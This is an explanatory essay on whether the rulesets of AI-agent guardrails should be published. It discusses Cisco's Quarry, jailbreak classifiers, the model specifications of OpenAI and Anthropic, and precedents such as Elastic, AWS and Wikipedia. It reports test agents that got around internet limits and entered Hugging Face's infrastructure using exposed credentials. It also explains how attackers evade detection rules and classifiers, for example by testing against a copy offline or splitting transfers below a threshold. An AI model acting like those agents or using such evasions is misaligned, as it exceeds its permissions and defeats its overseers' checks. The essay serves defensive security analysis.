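# Should the rules that guard AI agents be published?

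## What a guardrail ruleset contains and what publishing it reveals

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to run commands, send requests over a network and edit files, often for long stretches with nobody watching each step. Organisations that use agents set up guardrails, which are checks that can block, flag or alter an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions. A guardrail's ruleset is its full configuration, which consists of the rules or written policy, the thresholds, the exceptions, the tests and any details of the organisation that the rules depend on.

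Some organisations publish all or part of their rulesets, and others keep them confidential. Publishing a ruleset lets outsiders check, reuse and fix the rules. It also shows attackers what the defenders watch for and, if the list is complete, what they don't. People who argue about publication often have different parts of a ruleset in mind, and some parts reveal much more than others.

### Agents, tool calls and prompt injection

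A language model by itself only produces text. A developer turns it into an agent by wrapping it in a program, the harness, which gives the model a list of tools and scans its output for tool calls. A tool call is a request to use a tool, made up of the tool's name and some arguments, such as "read file" and the path of the file. The harness carries out the call and returns the result to the model as text. The model then makes its next call, and so on until the task ends. The whole run of messages, calls and results is a session. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to the servers that provide tools.

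A well-known weakness of this arrangement is that the model receives its user's instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, and cannot reliably tell the two apart. Anyone who can add text to a web page, email or code comment that the agent reads can therefore hide instructions there to try to make it act against its user's wishes. This attack is called prompt injection. An agent that follows the hidden instructions keeps every permission its owner gave it, so a system of passwords and access rights treats its actions as authorised.

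Agents can also act in unintended ways without an outside attacker. *ИИ-агент выполнял разрешённые команды, а в итоге проник в чужую инфраструктуру* (Antipov, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which agents in OpenAI's tests got around limits on their internet access and found exposed credentials. They then spent about two and a half days inside the working infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Specialists later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, most of which looked like ordinary operations.

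### Firewall rules, classifiers and specifications

Three kinds of ruleset guard agents, each at a different place. An agent firewall sits outside the model, inspects its tool calls and traffic, and allows or blocks them. Its simplest rule is a name on a list, as when administrators use DefenseClaw, an open-source tool from the networking company Cisco, to block particular MCP servers. Cisco says a block takes effect in two seconds (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

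A list of names can't stop an agent from misusing things it is allowed to access. A firewall needs rules about sequences of actions to do that, and in October 2026 Cisco released Project Quarry, a tool for writing them. Townsend (2026), in *Cisco Open Sources Quarry to Catch AI Agent Attacks*, describes it as a rule language for attacks that emerge only across a series of benign actions. Goodtech's *Cisco Quarry* compares it to Snort, an older system that applies written patterns to network traffic, and gives an example of a rule that raises an alert if an agent reads a file of credentials and then sends a request to an outside address within four steps.

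Neither step is suspicious alone. Agents routinely read configuration files to get the database passwords that programs need, and they routinely send outside requests to fetch documentation or call a supplier's service. A firewall that blocked either action would stop the agent from doing ordinary work. The rule therefore looks for an outside request soon after a secret is read, because a thief must get the secret before sending it out. But a legitimate program may also read an access key and then call the service the key is for, so any organisation that uses the rule will have to deal with false alarms.

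To apply such a rule the engine has to follow the whole session in order. Quarry compiles each rule, when it loads, into a symbolic finite automaton. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that takes in a sequence one item at a time and moves from state to state according to each item. In a symbolic one, a test on the item ("is this a read of a credentials file?") decides the move. Six states would be enough for the example rule:

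- The machine waits in an idle state until the agent reads a secret, and then moves to a state that means "four steps left".
- Every later step that is neither an outside request nor another read of a secret takes it down by one, through three, two and one, and back to idle.
- A fresh read of a secret puts it back to four.
- An outside request, arriving while any steps are left, sends it to the alert state.

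The machine raises an alert at an outside request if any of the previous four events was a read of a secret. It needs to store only its current state, however long the session grows.

Some tests inside a rule are exact checks on commands, matching strings and the order of operations. Others use classifiers or language models to judge whether a passage looks like a malicious instruction, or a vision model to find instructions hidden in an image. When a rule fires, Quarry returns the operations and fragments that triggered it so that a person can check them. Quarry does not block anything itself. Antipov notes that other components use its findings to warn, block or quarantine, and that it does not replace access control. Justin D'Souza, a chief executive quoted in Help Net Security's *Agent Beacon*, also separates detection from enforcement, listing a standard for detection rules and a policy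 layer that stops actions in real time as different ingredients of governing agents.

A jailbreak classifier is a trained model that predicts whether a request or an answer is an attempt to get forbidden output. Its ruleset has three parts: the model, a written policy that defines what is forbidden, and a threshold. The model gives each text a score between 0 and 1, and the guardrail blocks any text that scores at or above the threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more innocent requests. In an invented example, a service receives a million requests a day, and 100 of them are attacks. A threshold that stops 95% of attacks and 0.5% of innocent requests will block 95 attacks and about 5,000 innocent requests. A higher threshold might block only 1,000 innocent requests but let through 20 attacks instead of 5. Which is better depends on what the attacks can do,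 so two organisations with the same model and policy may reasonably choose different thresholds.

The written policy can be ordinary prose. Cisco describes a feature of its AI Defense product in which a customer states a threat in plain language and uploads any relevant internal policy documents. In its example, a bank worries that its customer-service agent will recommend stocks, and a simulated attack gets the agent to give trading advice in two turns. The bank asks for a policy against prescriptive financial advice, and the tool responds with questions about borderline cases: hypotheticals, analysis of market data, and general guidance. The bank's answers become part of the ruleset, which therefore contains information about the bank as well as about financial advice.

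A safety specification is a written statement of how a model should behave, which developers use to train the model or judge its conduct. OpenAI's Model Spec, public since 2024, is an example. A specification takes effect through training, not through a separate system that enforces it, and the trained model may depart from it. Readers of a published specification therefore learn where the developer wants the limits to be, but much less about where the model fails to keep to them. A firewall follows its written rules much more closely, because its engine executes them as written.

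### The six parts of a ruleset

When deciding whether to publish a ruleset, it helps to divide it into an engine, generic rules, thresholds, local values, exceptions and test cases. The example rule involves all six. The engine is the program that follows the session and runs the automaton. The generic rule is the pattern "read a secret, then send an outside request", which makes sense in any organisation. The threshold is four.

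Local values are the parts specific to one organisation. The engine cannot apply the generic rule until someone specifies which folders hold secrets and which addresses count as outside, and these will differ between a hospital and a software company. Cisco, describing a service that tests customers' agents by attacking them, notes that every deployment has its own tools, content sources and policy documents, and that what the owner has connected to the agent shapes the attack surface. Administrators learn from experience which exceptions to add. For example, a nightly backup job that reads a credential and then contacts a storage company will set off the alert every night until an administrator exempts it. Test cases are recorded or invented sessions labelled with the correct verdict, including some that should not raise the alert.

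Real products keep several of these parts in separate files. Cisco's glossary for DefenseClaw defines a policy snapshot as a compiled bundle of policy code, rules and data overlays. The rules come in named packs (default, strict, permissive or custom). The bundle's version number reflects both the rule pack and the suppressions (exceptions). A separate setting determines whether the guardrail only logs or also enforces. An organisation that separates its files this way could, in principle, share its rule pack and keep its suppressions private.

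The two kinds of reader learn different things from each part. The local values and the exception in the table are invented to go with Quarry's rule.

| Part | In the example rule | What a hostile reader learns | What a friendly reader learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine | The program that follows the session | Which events the guardrail can see at all, and any bugs in the code | Whether the program works as its owner claims, and how to fix it |
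| Generic rules | A secret read, then an outside request | Which behaviour raises an alert and, from a complete set, which does not | Which attacks the rules cover, which they miss, and what is worth reusing |
| Thresholds | Four steps | How far an action can go before the guardrail reacts | Whether the limit is sensible and how many false alarms to expect |
| Local values | The payments folder holds secrets; two suppliers' addresses count as inside | Where the secrets are and whom the organisation trusts | Little of use elsewhere, though an auditor can check that the entries are right |
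| Exceptions | The nightly backup job may do both steps | A route that the guardrail ignores | Where the rule misfires in practice, and whether the owner has waived too much |
| Test cases | Sessions that should and should not raise the alert | What the owner has tried, and by inference what it has not | Evidence that the rule works, and a way to recheck it after a change |

A hostile reader gains most from the rows for local values and exceptions, where a well-intentioned stranger gains least. Generic rules are the hard case, because both readers want the same thing from them. A pilot project at Communications Security Establishment Canada, the country's signals intelligence agency, shows how close the two readings are. One AI model, Opus 4.8, turned public reports of attacks into proposed detection rules, and another, Mythos, looked for ways an adversary could get past each one. The agency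 used the results to improve the rules before its analysts reviewed them. An attacker with the same rules and a comparable model could run the same search and keep the results private.

Publishers of open rules count on readers to report the problems they find. Help Net Security's *Agent Threat Rules* describes an open format with more than 400 rules for threats to agents. Each rule specifies the attack pattern it matches, the field it inspects (such as the model's input or the arguments of a tool call) and its test cases. Separate software evaluates the rules. On its own site, the Agent Threat Rules project asks readers to report any bypass they find, which it calls the "most valuable contribution", and any rule that flags legitimate content.

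Parts also reveal more together than separately. An attacker who knows only that a service's jailbreak classifier blocks at 0.7 can do almost nothing with that number. With a copy of the model, the attacker can score many drafts in private and send only one that scores below 0.7. The number four in the Quarry rule is meaningful to anyone who reads it, even without a copy of a model.

An owner can also describe a rule without publishing it. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* names each detector and describes it in a sentence or two. One detects searches for credential files, and another detects a program file encoded into the text of a command. Customers and attackers both learn what Google looks for, but the descriptions leave out much of the detail that would show exactly what each detector does and doesn't catch.

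### What Cisco released with Quarry

Cisco published the source code for Quarry, including its language and engine, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and modify it. According to Antipov, the release also included a command-line scanner, a kit for building Quarry into Python programs, a plugin for AI coding assistants and some example rules. He says Cisco already uses Quarry in AI Defense and plans to connect it to DefenseClaw later. He does not list the rules that AI Defense runs for its customers, so his account does not show that Cisco released those too.

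An attacker who read a complete production ruleset could infer that any behaviour it left out would go unnoticed. Cisco published only examples, so a gap may just be something it chose not to illustrate. The examples let outsiders test whether Quarry's engine follows sessions correctly, but not how well Cisco's customers are protected. Even Cisco's own evidence on the Hugging Face incident is indirect, because it worked out from the published timeline where Quarry might have caught the agents and had not run the tool on the real logs.

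Cisco intends Quarry to become an open standard in which specialists develop and check rules together. It also encourages users to write their own rules and test them first, and advises reviewing any rule written by an AI model before switching on blocking. An organisation that follows this advice will soon have its own ruleset, with local values and exceptions, and will have to decide whether to publish it.

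### Kerckhoffs's principle and security by obscurity

The standard argument against secret designs comes from cryptography. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military cipher. The second is that the system's material part, meaning its tables, codebooks and devices, must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into the enemy's hands without trouble. The key does have to stay secret, and his third requirement was that correspondents should be able to remember it without written notes and change it whenever they liked. He reasoned that too many people in an army handle the apparatus for its design to stay secret, while an army that loses a key can quickly choose another.

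Modern writers state Kerckhoffs's principle more generally, saying that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows its whole design, as long as a changeable key stays secret. Security by obscurity is the opposite practice of relying on a design's secrecy as a main protection.

The principle does not require publication, so designers may keep a cipher secret even if it would remain secure after capture. The US National Security Agency, for example, has long kept some of its ciphers classified while approving public ones for other uses. Secrecy makes a sound design somewhat harder to attack, and the design still holds if the secret leaks, whereas an organisation that relies on secrecy has no protection left after a leak. One can tell whether an organisation relies on secrecy by asking what an attacker could do within hours of seeing its ruleset that they could not do before.

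Some guardrails still work after an attacker has read them. Pogorelec (2026), in *Hottest cybersecurity open-source tools of the month*, describes Wirken, a gateway between messaging apps and agents. It is designed on the assumption that any agent can turn against its owner, and it limits what a compromised one can reach. An agent that is denied access to a folder can't get in by reading the rule. A firewall that permits only a short list of addresses also still works when the list is public, provided that nobody hostile controls an address on it. Publishing a list of blocked addresses is riskier, because every address not on the list is open.

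Kerckhoffs's principle is harder to apply to Quarry's rule, which infers intent from a pattern that readers can try to avoid. The rule also has nothing that works like a key. Its threshold is easy to change, which is one of Kerckhoffs's requirements for a key, but it is also easy to guess. If the window could be any length from 1 to 32 steps, hiding it would add only five bits of uncertainty, whereas a modern cipher commonly uses a key of 128 bits or more. The principle is therefore clear for the parts of a guardrail that limit access, but much less clear for the parts that recognise bad behaviour, which is where most of the disagreement about publication lies.

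Advocates of publication argue that attackers will learn the rules anyway, so defenders should let everyone inspect and improve them. Advocates of secrecy argue that detection rules have no separate secret key to protect them once they are public, so publishing them lets attackers test their attacks in advance. Advocates of graded disclosure would release different parts to different readers or at different times, sharing generic rules more freely than local values and exceptions.

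## The case for publishing rulesets

Advocates of publication take most of their arguments from computer security, where people debated secret designs long before AI agents existed. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, ask what AI developers could learn from that debate. They concede that secrecy can make a sound design harder to attack, but argue that relying on it gives owners a false sense of security. They add that, over decades, closed systems have tended to end up with weaker designs.

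Hall and colleagues describe three benefits of transparency in AI that also apply to rulesets: makers state what their systems don't protect against, outsiders find and report flaws, and the public gets some grounds for trusting technology it can't avoid. They write about AI as a whole, including training data and model weights, and mention guardrails only briefly.

### Stating what a ruleset does not cover

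A security engineer's threat model states which attacks a system should withstand, under what conditions, and which it does not address. Hall and colleagues think AI researchers have worked much more on what their systems guarantee than on what the systems don't guarantee. They want the list of exclusions to be complete enough that anyone who thinks of a new threat can look up whether the system covers it.

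Quarry's example rule raises an alert if an agent reads a secret and contacts an outside address within four steps. A threat model for it might state that the rule covers theft over the network, but not secrets sent more than four steps after the agent reads them or sent to an address the organisation trusts. It might also state that the rule assumes the engine sees every tool call and has a full list of the folders that hold secrets. A customer who reads this, rather than only a brochure promising "credential theft detection", knows to add another safeguard, such as a limit on which folders the agent can open.

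Publishing a system's assumptions also helps people respond when one of them fails. The full version of *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025) mentions the breaking of SIDH, a method for agreeing on encryption keys. The researchers who broke it could announce at once that their attack extended to SIKE, a leading candidate for encryption that would resist quantum computers, because SIKE's designers had made its reliance on SIDH public. Guardrails have similar dependencies. If five vendors build on the same open classifier and someone finds a serious flaw in it, their customers can react quickly only if the vendors have told them they use it.

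Attackers can read a threat model too, and the more exact it is, the more they gain. HOL Guard's makers call their open-source agent firewall "not a complete prompt-injection preventer", which warns customers but gives attackers almost nothing they could use. An exact detail, such as the number of steps in a detection window, is more useful to attackers.

### Many reviewers and a way to report flaws

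The best-known argument for openness is that more readers find more mistakes. Programmers call this Linus's law: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." If each reviewer independently has a 10% chance of spotting a particular gap in a rule, the chance that at least one of *n* reviewers finds it is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 41% for five reviewers and over 99% for fifty. Real reviewers aren't independent, since people with the same training tend to miss the same things, so fifty colleagues may be less likely to find the gap than ten strangers. This is a reason to look for readers outside the company as well as more inside it.

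Cryptography offers a useful precedent for publishing rulesets. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology chooses encryption methods through contests lasting several rounds, in which every entrant must publish a full description of its method and anyone may try to break it. Hall and colleagues note that companies then use the tested methods inside products whose wider design they keep secret. This shows that a company can publish a shared component for everyone to attack without publishing the rest of its product.

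Outside attackers can also show that a whole approach is unsound, which is harder for people who have built their product on it. Hall and colleagues give the example of anonymisation. Companies such as AOL and Netflix released user data with the names removed, believing that this protected their users, but researchers identified people in it. These attacks persuaded companies and other researchers to take the risk seriously, and privacy research shifted towards methods with exact mathematical guarantees. The episode also shows a risk of publishing, since AOL and Netflix could not take the data back.

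Reviewers who find a flaw need a way to report it. The usual method in computer security is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately and publishes after a delay that leaves time for a fix. Readers of Agent Threat Rules, the open format for agent rules, are already asked to report bypasses. But according to Hall and colleagues, the terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage the work needed to find flaws, and some developers have told researchers to redact parts of their findings. A company that published its ruleset but banned people from testing the system behind it would lose much of the benefit of publishing, because readers can spot a possible gap in the rules but have to test the system to confirm it.

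### Guardrails that someone else chose

Most people whose data passes through an agent don't choose the agent or its guardrails. Someone else does, such as their bank or employer. Few of them could judge a ruleset, but Hall and colleagues argue that few people understand encryption either, yet everyone who types a card number into a web page benefits from the experts who examined the protocol. They don't expect the market to provide this scrutiny unaided, because users can't see the danger and so don't demand openness, which leaves companies with little reason to offer it.

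This is a strong argument for independent scrutiny, but a weaker one for publication. One of their own examples of what earns public trust is certification in civil engineering, and an inspector can certify a bridge without putting the drawings online. Publication removes the need to trust an inspector, but readers still have to take the owner's word that the service actually runs the published ruleset. Customers may be able to check this if the software runs on their own machines, but they usually can't if it's a classifier on a company's servers.

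### Controls that survive being read

Publication may also change how a team designs its guardrails. A team that expects attackers to read its rules has good reason to rely on controls that still work when attackers know about them, such as narrow permissions, human approval for risky actions, and sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a program can reach). The team could get by for some time with a list of suspicious phrases if it expected its rules to stay secret.

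*LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, from OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues common software weaknesses, describes a bank's chatbot with a limit of $5,000 a day on each user's transactions. The limit is in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. If the limit exists only there, the model has to enforce it, and an attacker who persuades the model to ignore it can move any amount.

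Suppose instead that the bank's payment system refuses any transfer that would take an account's total for the day over $5,000, regardless of the model's output. An attacker can take at most $5,000 a day from an account whether or not they have read the limit, though one who hasn't may have a transfer refused first. The bank loses practically nothing by publishing the figure, and could print it in its terms and conditions.

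The same figure would be worth hiding in a detection rule. If the bank raises an alert only when a single transfer exceeds $5,000, an attacker who knows this can take $20,000 in five transfers of $4,000 without triggering an alert. Hall and colleagues concede more generally that AI developers rely on metrics at many stages, including in guardrails, and that disclosing a metric can make it easier to game. They say that security has no good analogue to this problem, so the lessons they draw from security are least reliable for scores and thresholds.

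Even a sound permission system contains details that an attacker would want. OWASP warns that a prompt describing each role's permissions could help attackers seek more access. The bank can safely announce that no agent may exceed the cap, but it has little reason to publish a list of which agent can reach which database.

Human approval falls somewhere between a cap and an alert. HOL Guard pauses an AI coding assistant when it tries something risky and asks the user whether to go ahead. Knowing the triggers doesn't get an attacker past the user, but it may help them find an action that triggers no question. Pogorelec (2026), in *HOL Guard*, reports that HOL, the company behind the tool, publishes the triggers on purpose. Its president, Michael Kantor, said, "I don't think hiding detector signatures is a real security boundary." The tool also examines what a command would do, including which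 sensitive files it would open and where it would send data. Pogorelec thinks someone who has read the code could probably reword a command to get past the simple checks, but would find it harder to fool those that examine behaviour.

By the same reasoning, OWASP advises developers not to treat a system prompt as a secret or a security control. It tells them to keep passwords and keys out of the prompt and to enforce permissions in ordinary software outside the model. That software gives the same answer every time and leaves a record people can audit. Where an agent's tasks need different levels of access, OWASP recommends using several agents, each with only the access its task requires. On this view, if a leaked prompt does serious damage, the developer's mistake was putting something in it that belonged elsewhere.

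But OWASP does not advise publishing system prompts, and the same page lists internal rules among the things developers should keep confidential. A team could follow all of OWASP's advice and design every control as though attackers had already read it, which is all Kerckhoffs asked for, and still keep the whole ruleset private. Advocates of publication can answer that a team under deadline will forget an imaginary reader much more easily than a real one. That seems plausible, though OWASP doesn't compare teams that publish with teams that don't.

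### Elastic's open detection rules

Elastic, which sells search and security software, has gone further than most companies in its field. In 2020 it published the rules for its security-monitoring product, which searches an organisation's records for signs of attack. It later published those for its endpoint software, which runs on customers' computers and blocks malicious programs. *Continued leadership in open and transparent security* stresses that Elastic released "the entire set of rules and signatures" that actively block threats. A gap in this set is therefore a gap in that layer of the product, unlike a gap in Cisco's examples for Quarry.

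Elastic's main reason for publishing its rules is that customers buy security software to reduce risk, and can't tell how much risk remains if they can't see what the software does. Customers who can read the rules can focus their own effort on the gaps that matter most to them. Elastic accepts that critics will find gaps and mock them in public, but hopes most will help fix them. It also accepts that competitors may copy its rules without contributing anything back.

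Elastic argues that attackers will get the detection logic anyway, a claim that needs its own evidence. It also says it tries to write rules that work even against someone who has read them. It does this by targeting techniques that attackers would find hard to do without and by putting further layers of protection behind each rule. Quarry's example rule partly fits this description, since a thief can't avoid either of the two actions it looks for but doesn't have to take both within its four-step window.

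Elastic has a commercial interest in publishing its rules. It sells the software that runs them and says its advantage comes partly from that software, so free rules may bring in customers. A company whose rules were its whole product would worry more about copying. Elastic's rules also mostly concern malicious programs on ordinary computers, so its experience is only indirect evidence about jailbreak classifiers.

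### Why safety specifications need a public text

The case for publishing a safety specification is stronger than the case for publishing a firewall's rules, because people disagree more about how a model should behave. Nearly everyone agrees that a firewall should stop stolen passwords from leaving, so an outsider can test one without reading its rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants help with a business plan for a tobacco company. A model could write the plan or first ask the user to justify the business ethically, and reasonable people might prefer either. Under OpenAI's published text the second response is a violation, so a user who gets a lecture can point to the passage and report a fault instead of just complaining.

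OpenAI says a public target helps people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives nearly the same reason for publishing its own specification, called a constitution.

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced that a new version of the company's Model Spec was being placed in the public domain under a Creative Commons CC0 licence, so anyone can reuse the text without asking. OpenAI also released the prompts it used to test whether its models followed the text. The Spec ranks instructions by authority, from root rules that nobody can override in a conversation down to guidelines that a user can override by implication, and gives examples of good and bad answers. OpenAI says it usually writes the Spec zero to three months ahead of its models' behaviour, so some mismatches are expected.

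OpenAI also says what it leaves out. Its *Model Spec* (2025) says that the public version "may not include every detail" but is fully consistent with the behaviour OpenAI intends. The 2026 post adds that the Spec doesn't cover the whole training process or every distinction in internal policy. The Spec also doesn't describe the monitoring and enforcement around the model, which is where most of the guardrails in a commercial service would be. OpenAI may also insert system messages that outside developers can't see. It promises to disclose significant changes in behaviour made this way in its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT.

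Anthropic released its current constitution in January 2026, also under CC0. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recounts that a user had already got Claude to reproduce a version of it, which Anthropic confirmed was genuine. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) consists mostly of values and the reasons for them, with a short list of things Claude must never do. It covers Anthropic's general-access models, but some specialised models don't fully fit it.

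Anthropic also gives Claude more specific guidelines, and Askell and colleagues say that it may publish some of them and use others mainly in training "without broad publication". They say these guidelines might cover topics such as ambiguous cybersecurity requests and how to handle particular jailbreak patterns. They do not say which topics will stay private, but jailbreak patterns would be an obvious candidate, since publishing those guidelines would show attackers which tricks Anthropic has noticed.

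Both companies therefore publish what they want their models to do and reserve the right to withhold finer detail. Publishing these aims poses little security risk, since they don't show where the models fall short of them. But withholding the detail makes it harder for outsiders to judge a model's behaviour. Someone who meets a strange refusal may not know whether the model has malfunctioned or is following a private guideline. Anthropic says that every guideline should be explicable by the constitution's principles, and OpenAI promises consistency with its Spec, but outsiders can't check this without seeing the private guidelines. They can still hold each company to its public text. If a model contradicts that text, something has gone wrong, whether the cause is a training failure or a private guideline.

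Publishing rulesets has led to some changes in them. OpenAI says it has made many revisions to its Model Spec in response to public feedback. Before the February 2025 version, it ran pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules, and some of their views affected the text. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record further changes in September 2025 based on public input, and the company was still revising the Spec in August 2026. However, OpenAI sought out some of the people who gave this feedback, and a company that only posts its rules may not receive any.

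### Who will do the reviewing

The weakest premise in the case for publishing rulesets is that outsiders will read them. Hall and colleagues cite the security writer Bruce Schneier's warning that open source improves security only if people study the code and developers fix faults promptly. They also cite an argument that people who benefit from open software have too little incentive to develop it further.

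Suppose, for example, that 1,000 organisations use the same open rule, and a gap in it costs each of them an average of $300 a year. An expert could find the gap for $10,000. That is far less than the $300,000 the users lose together each year, but no single user would spend $10,000 to save $300 a year, and each can reasonably hope that another will pay. An attacker doesn't have this problem, because the attacker keeps everything gained from exploiting the gap.

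Famous documents do attract readers. For example, Mor, Abend and colleagues analyze Claude's constitution at length in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. But a small vendor's rule for spotting suspicious file transfers is unlikely to attract similar attention.

The usual answer is a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders who report flaws. In the invented example, a vendor that sells to all 1,000 organisations could pay the $10,000 and recover it through its prices. Elastic extended its bounty programme to its detection rules in December 2024 and announced the change publicly in January 2025. It invited researchers to find ways around the rules, starting with those for Windows computers. Because the researchers can read the rules, they can spend their time on likely gaps instead of guessing what the product looks for.

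Bounty programmes now have the problem of too many reports. Elastic received more than 1,390 through its whole programme in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined, and attributes the rise to language models that make reports very easy to write. It built an AI system to sort them at about $2 a report, or under $3,000 for the half-year. On 764 reports whose outcome was already known, the system's decisions matched those of human engineers 85% of the time, which leaves about 115 disagreements. Elastic still sends reports on to people for review. It does not say how many of the 1,390 concerned detection rules, or how many found a real flaw, so the figures show that payment attracts reports but not how much the rules have improved.

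A company also has to act on what reviewers find. Elastic found that tuning and maintenance outnumbered new rules in the last 600 proposed changes to its open detection rules. If a company publishes a ruleset and then neglects it, attackers will be able to use it to find old gaps that are still open.

A company can also pay auditors to review private rules, showing them everything under a confidentiality agreement and committing in advance to publish their report, as some security firms' clients already do. Such an audit doesn't depend on volunteers, who are in short supply, or give attackers the rules. But the auditors see the ruleset as it stood that month, and most organisations change theirs whenever they connect a new tool or add an exception. With a public ruleset, anyone who thinks of a new attack can check it against the current version, including customers who could never afford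 their own audit.

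## The case for keeping rulesets secret

Advocates of secrecy can accept Kerckhoffs's principle for ciphers and for controls that limit what an agent can reach. They object to publishing rules that try to recognise bad behaviour. These rules have no secret key, so an attacker with a copy can test attacks in private until one passes.

### The missing key

A good cipher protects a message about equally well with any key, so its user can pick a key at random and replace it in moments if it leaks.

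If a designer chose a detection rule's settings at random to serve as its key, most choices would make a bad detector. With a window of one step, Quarry's example rule would miss any thief who took other steps between reading a secret and sending it. With a window of 10,000 steps, it would raise an alert almost every time an agent read a password and later fetched a web page. Few settings catch attacks without flagging ordinary work, and those few produce the same result in most cases, so an attack that gets past one will often get past the others.

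A detection rule is also only a rough proxy for harm. Some thefts don't fit the pattern in Quarry's rule, and an attacker needs to find only one.

Publishing a ruleset makes it much easier to search for attacks that get past it. In an invented example, one in every 1,000 variants of an attack gets past a jailbreak classifier. An attacker with a copy of the classifier will need to test about 1,000 variants on average, and the defender sees none of these tests. An attacker without a copy has to send each variant to the live service. If the service closes an account after ten blocked requests, each account has about a 1% chance of success (1 − 0.999¹⁰). The attacker will need roughly 100 accounts and will leave the defender about 1,000 blocked attempts to study. The classifier has the same gaps in both cases, but secrecy makes them slower and riskier to find. How much secrecy helps in practice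 depends on how well the service detects probing.

Repairing a classifier also takes longer than changing a key. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that the company can often fix a weakness in its classifiers within one to ten days by adjusting them. If an attack exposes a fundamental flaw, the fix may take weeks or months.

One answer is that a trained classifier's parameters, the large set of numbers that training produces, are something like a key. A developer could publish the method and keep the parameters private. But replacing the parameters means training and testing the classifier again, and a second classifier trained on similar data will probably make many of the same mistakes, so an attacker may be able to practise on a substitute classifier.

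Some of the best support for secrecy comes from people who favour openness. In *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, Hall, Mundahl and Park concede that disclosed metrics are easier to game. They cite the economist Charles Goodhart, known for observing that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to aim at it, and accept that this seems to count against disclosing metrics widely.

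Hall and colleagues remark that security has no good analogue to this problem. That is true of ciphers, but less true of security as a whole. Spam filters and firewalls also try to recognise bad behaviour, and their owners have long worried about attackers who read the rules. Hall and colleagues also argue the other side, that metrics are an essential part of how an AI system works, so anyone who studies the system without them will probably understand it poorly, but they leave the conflict unresolved.

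### Amazon's firewall rules

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, offers a firewall that inspects requests to a customer's website and blocks those that look like attacks. Customers can write their own rules or use sets that AWS maintains. The firewall can also protect AgentCore Gateway, an AWS service that connects agents to tools. AWS's *Baseline rule groups* says the company tries to tell customers enough to use its rules "without giving bad actors what they need to circumvent the rules".

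AWS publishes each rule's name, the part of a request it inspects and the action it takes. It gives exact figures for size limits, such as 2,048 bytes for the query string at the end of a web address. But for rules that match a list of suspicious patterns, it gives only an example or two, such as two of the scanning programs that one rule looks for.

AWS sensibly publishes the exact length limit for web addresses but not the full list of scanner names its firewall blocks. A customer whose own pages use very long addresses needs the limit to work out why the firewall is blocking them. Few customers need every scanner's name, and an attacker with the full list could choose a name that isn't on it. AWS even discloses that several rules leave part of a large request unchecked, because they inspect the body only up to a certain size, which is 16 KB by default for AgentCore Gateway. Attackers can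 read this too, but without it customers wouldn't know to raise the limit, which AWS allows up to 64 KB.

AWS offers no evidence that withholding the patterns reduces successful attacks, and withholding them makes it harder for customers to trace problems after an update. In January 2026, AWS's changelog described an update to one set of rules as "Improved detection signatures for all the rules." A customer whose site began turning away legitimate visitors after that update couldn't tell from the note which pattern had changed. AWS asks customers who need more detail to contact its support centre.

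### Wikipedia's hidden edit filters

English Wikipedia has a written guideline on when volunteers may hide the rules in its edit filters. These filters check each edit before the site saves it, and can tag the edit, warn the editor or refuse the change. *You Shall Not Publish* (Vaseva and Müller-Birn, 2020) studied all 954 filters created by January 2019. The original plan was to hide every filter, but the community objected and adopted the guideline, which allows hiding "only where necessary", such as in cases of long-term abuse where the person a filter targets could read it and find a way around it.

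One of the public filters catches new users who add a run of capital letters to an article. A newcomer who sets it off by accident isn't trying to evade it, and a warning that explains the problem may be all they need. But a persistent vandal will read the filter and come back with an edit it doesn't match.

A rule that stops a coding agent from deleting the wrong folder by mistake can usually be public, because nobody is trying to get past it. But if a rule for detecting prompt injection is published, attackers will adapt to it. Some agents can also search the web, so they may find the published rules meant to restrain them.

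Wikipedia's volunteers did not always follow their guideline. They had hidden 593 of the 954 filters, including 91 of the 201 active ones. Vaseva and Müller-Birn found that the volunteers in charge sometimes hid filters against ordinary vandalism, including one called "Common vandal phrases", despite a consensus that such filters should be public. They usually published these in the end. Their initial caution is understandable, since publishing the wrong filter may help a vandal, while hiding one needlessly is unlikely to draw complaints.

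Secrecy about the rules can also lead to secrecy about their existence. On Wikimedia Phabricator, where developers discuss Wikipedia's software, one contributor proposed removing hidden filters from the public list because it shows long-term abusers how many filters target them and when each one was last changed. The list does leak this information, but Vaseva and Müller-Birn could count the hidden filters, and notice some that should have been public, only because it gave the filters' names.

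### When the list of blocked topics is itself dangerous

Publishing a precise list of what a weapons classifier blocks might teach readers something dangerous, because it would show what specialists think a weapon-maker most needs to know. Publishing the test cases could be worse, because developers need examples of dangerous answers to check that the classifier blocks them. Not every rule carries this risk. A firewall rule against sending passwords to strangers, for example, doesn't teach anyone how to steal them.

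Anthropic guards its models against this kind of misuse with Constitutional Classifiers. The developers write a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, called a constitution (separate from the constitution that sets out Claude's values). A language model generates example conversations from the list, and the developers train classifiers on them.

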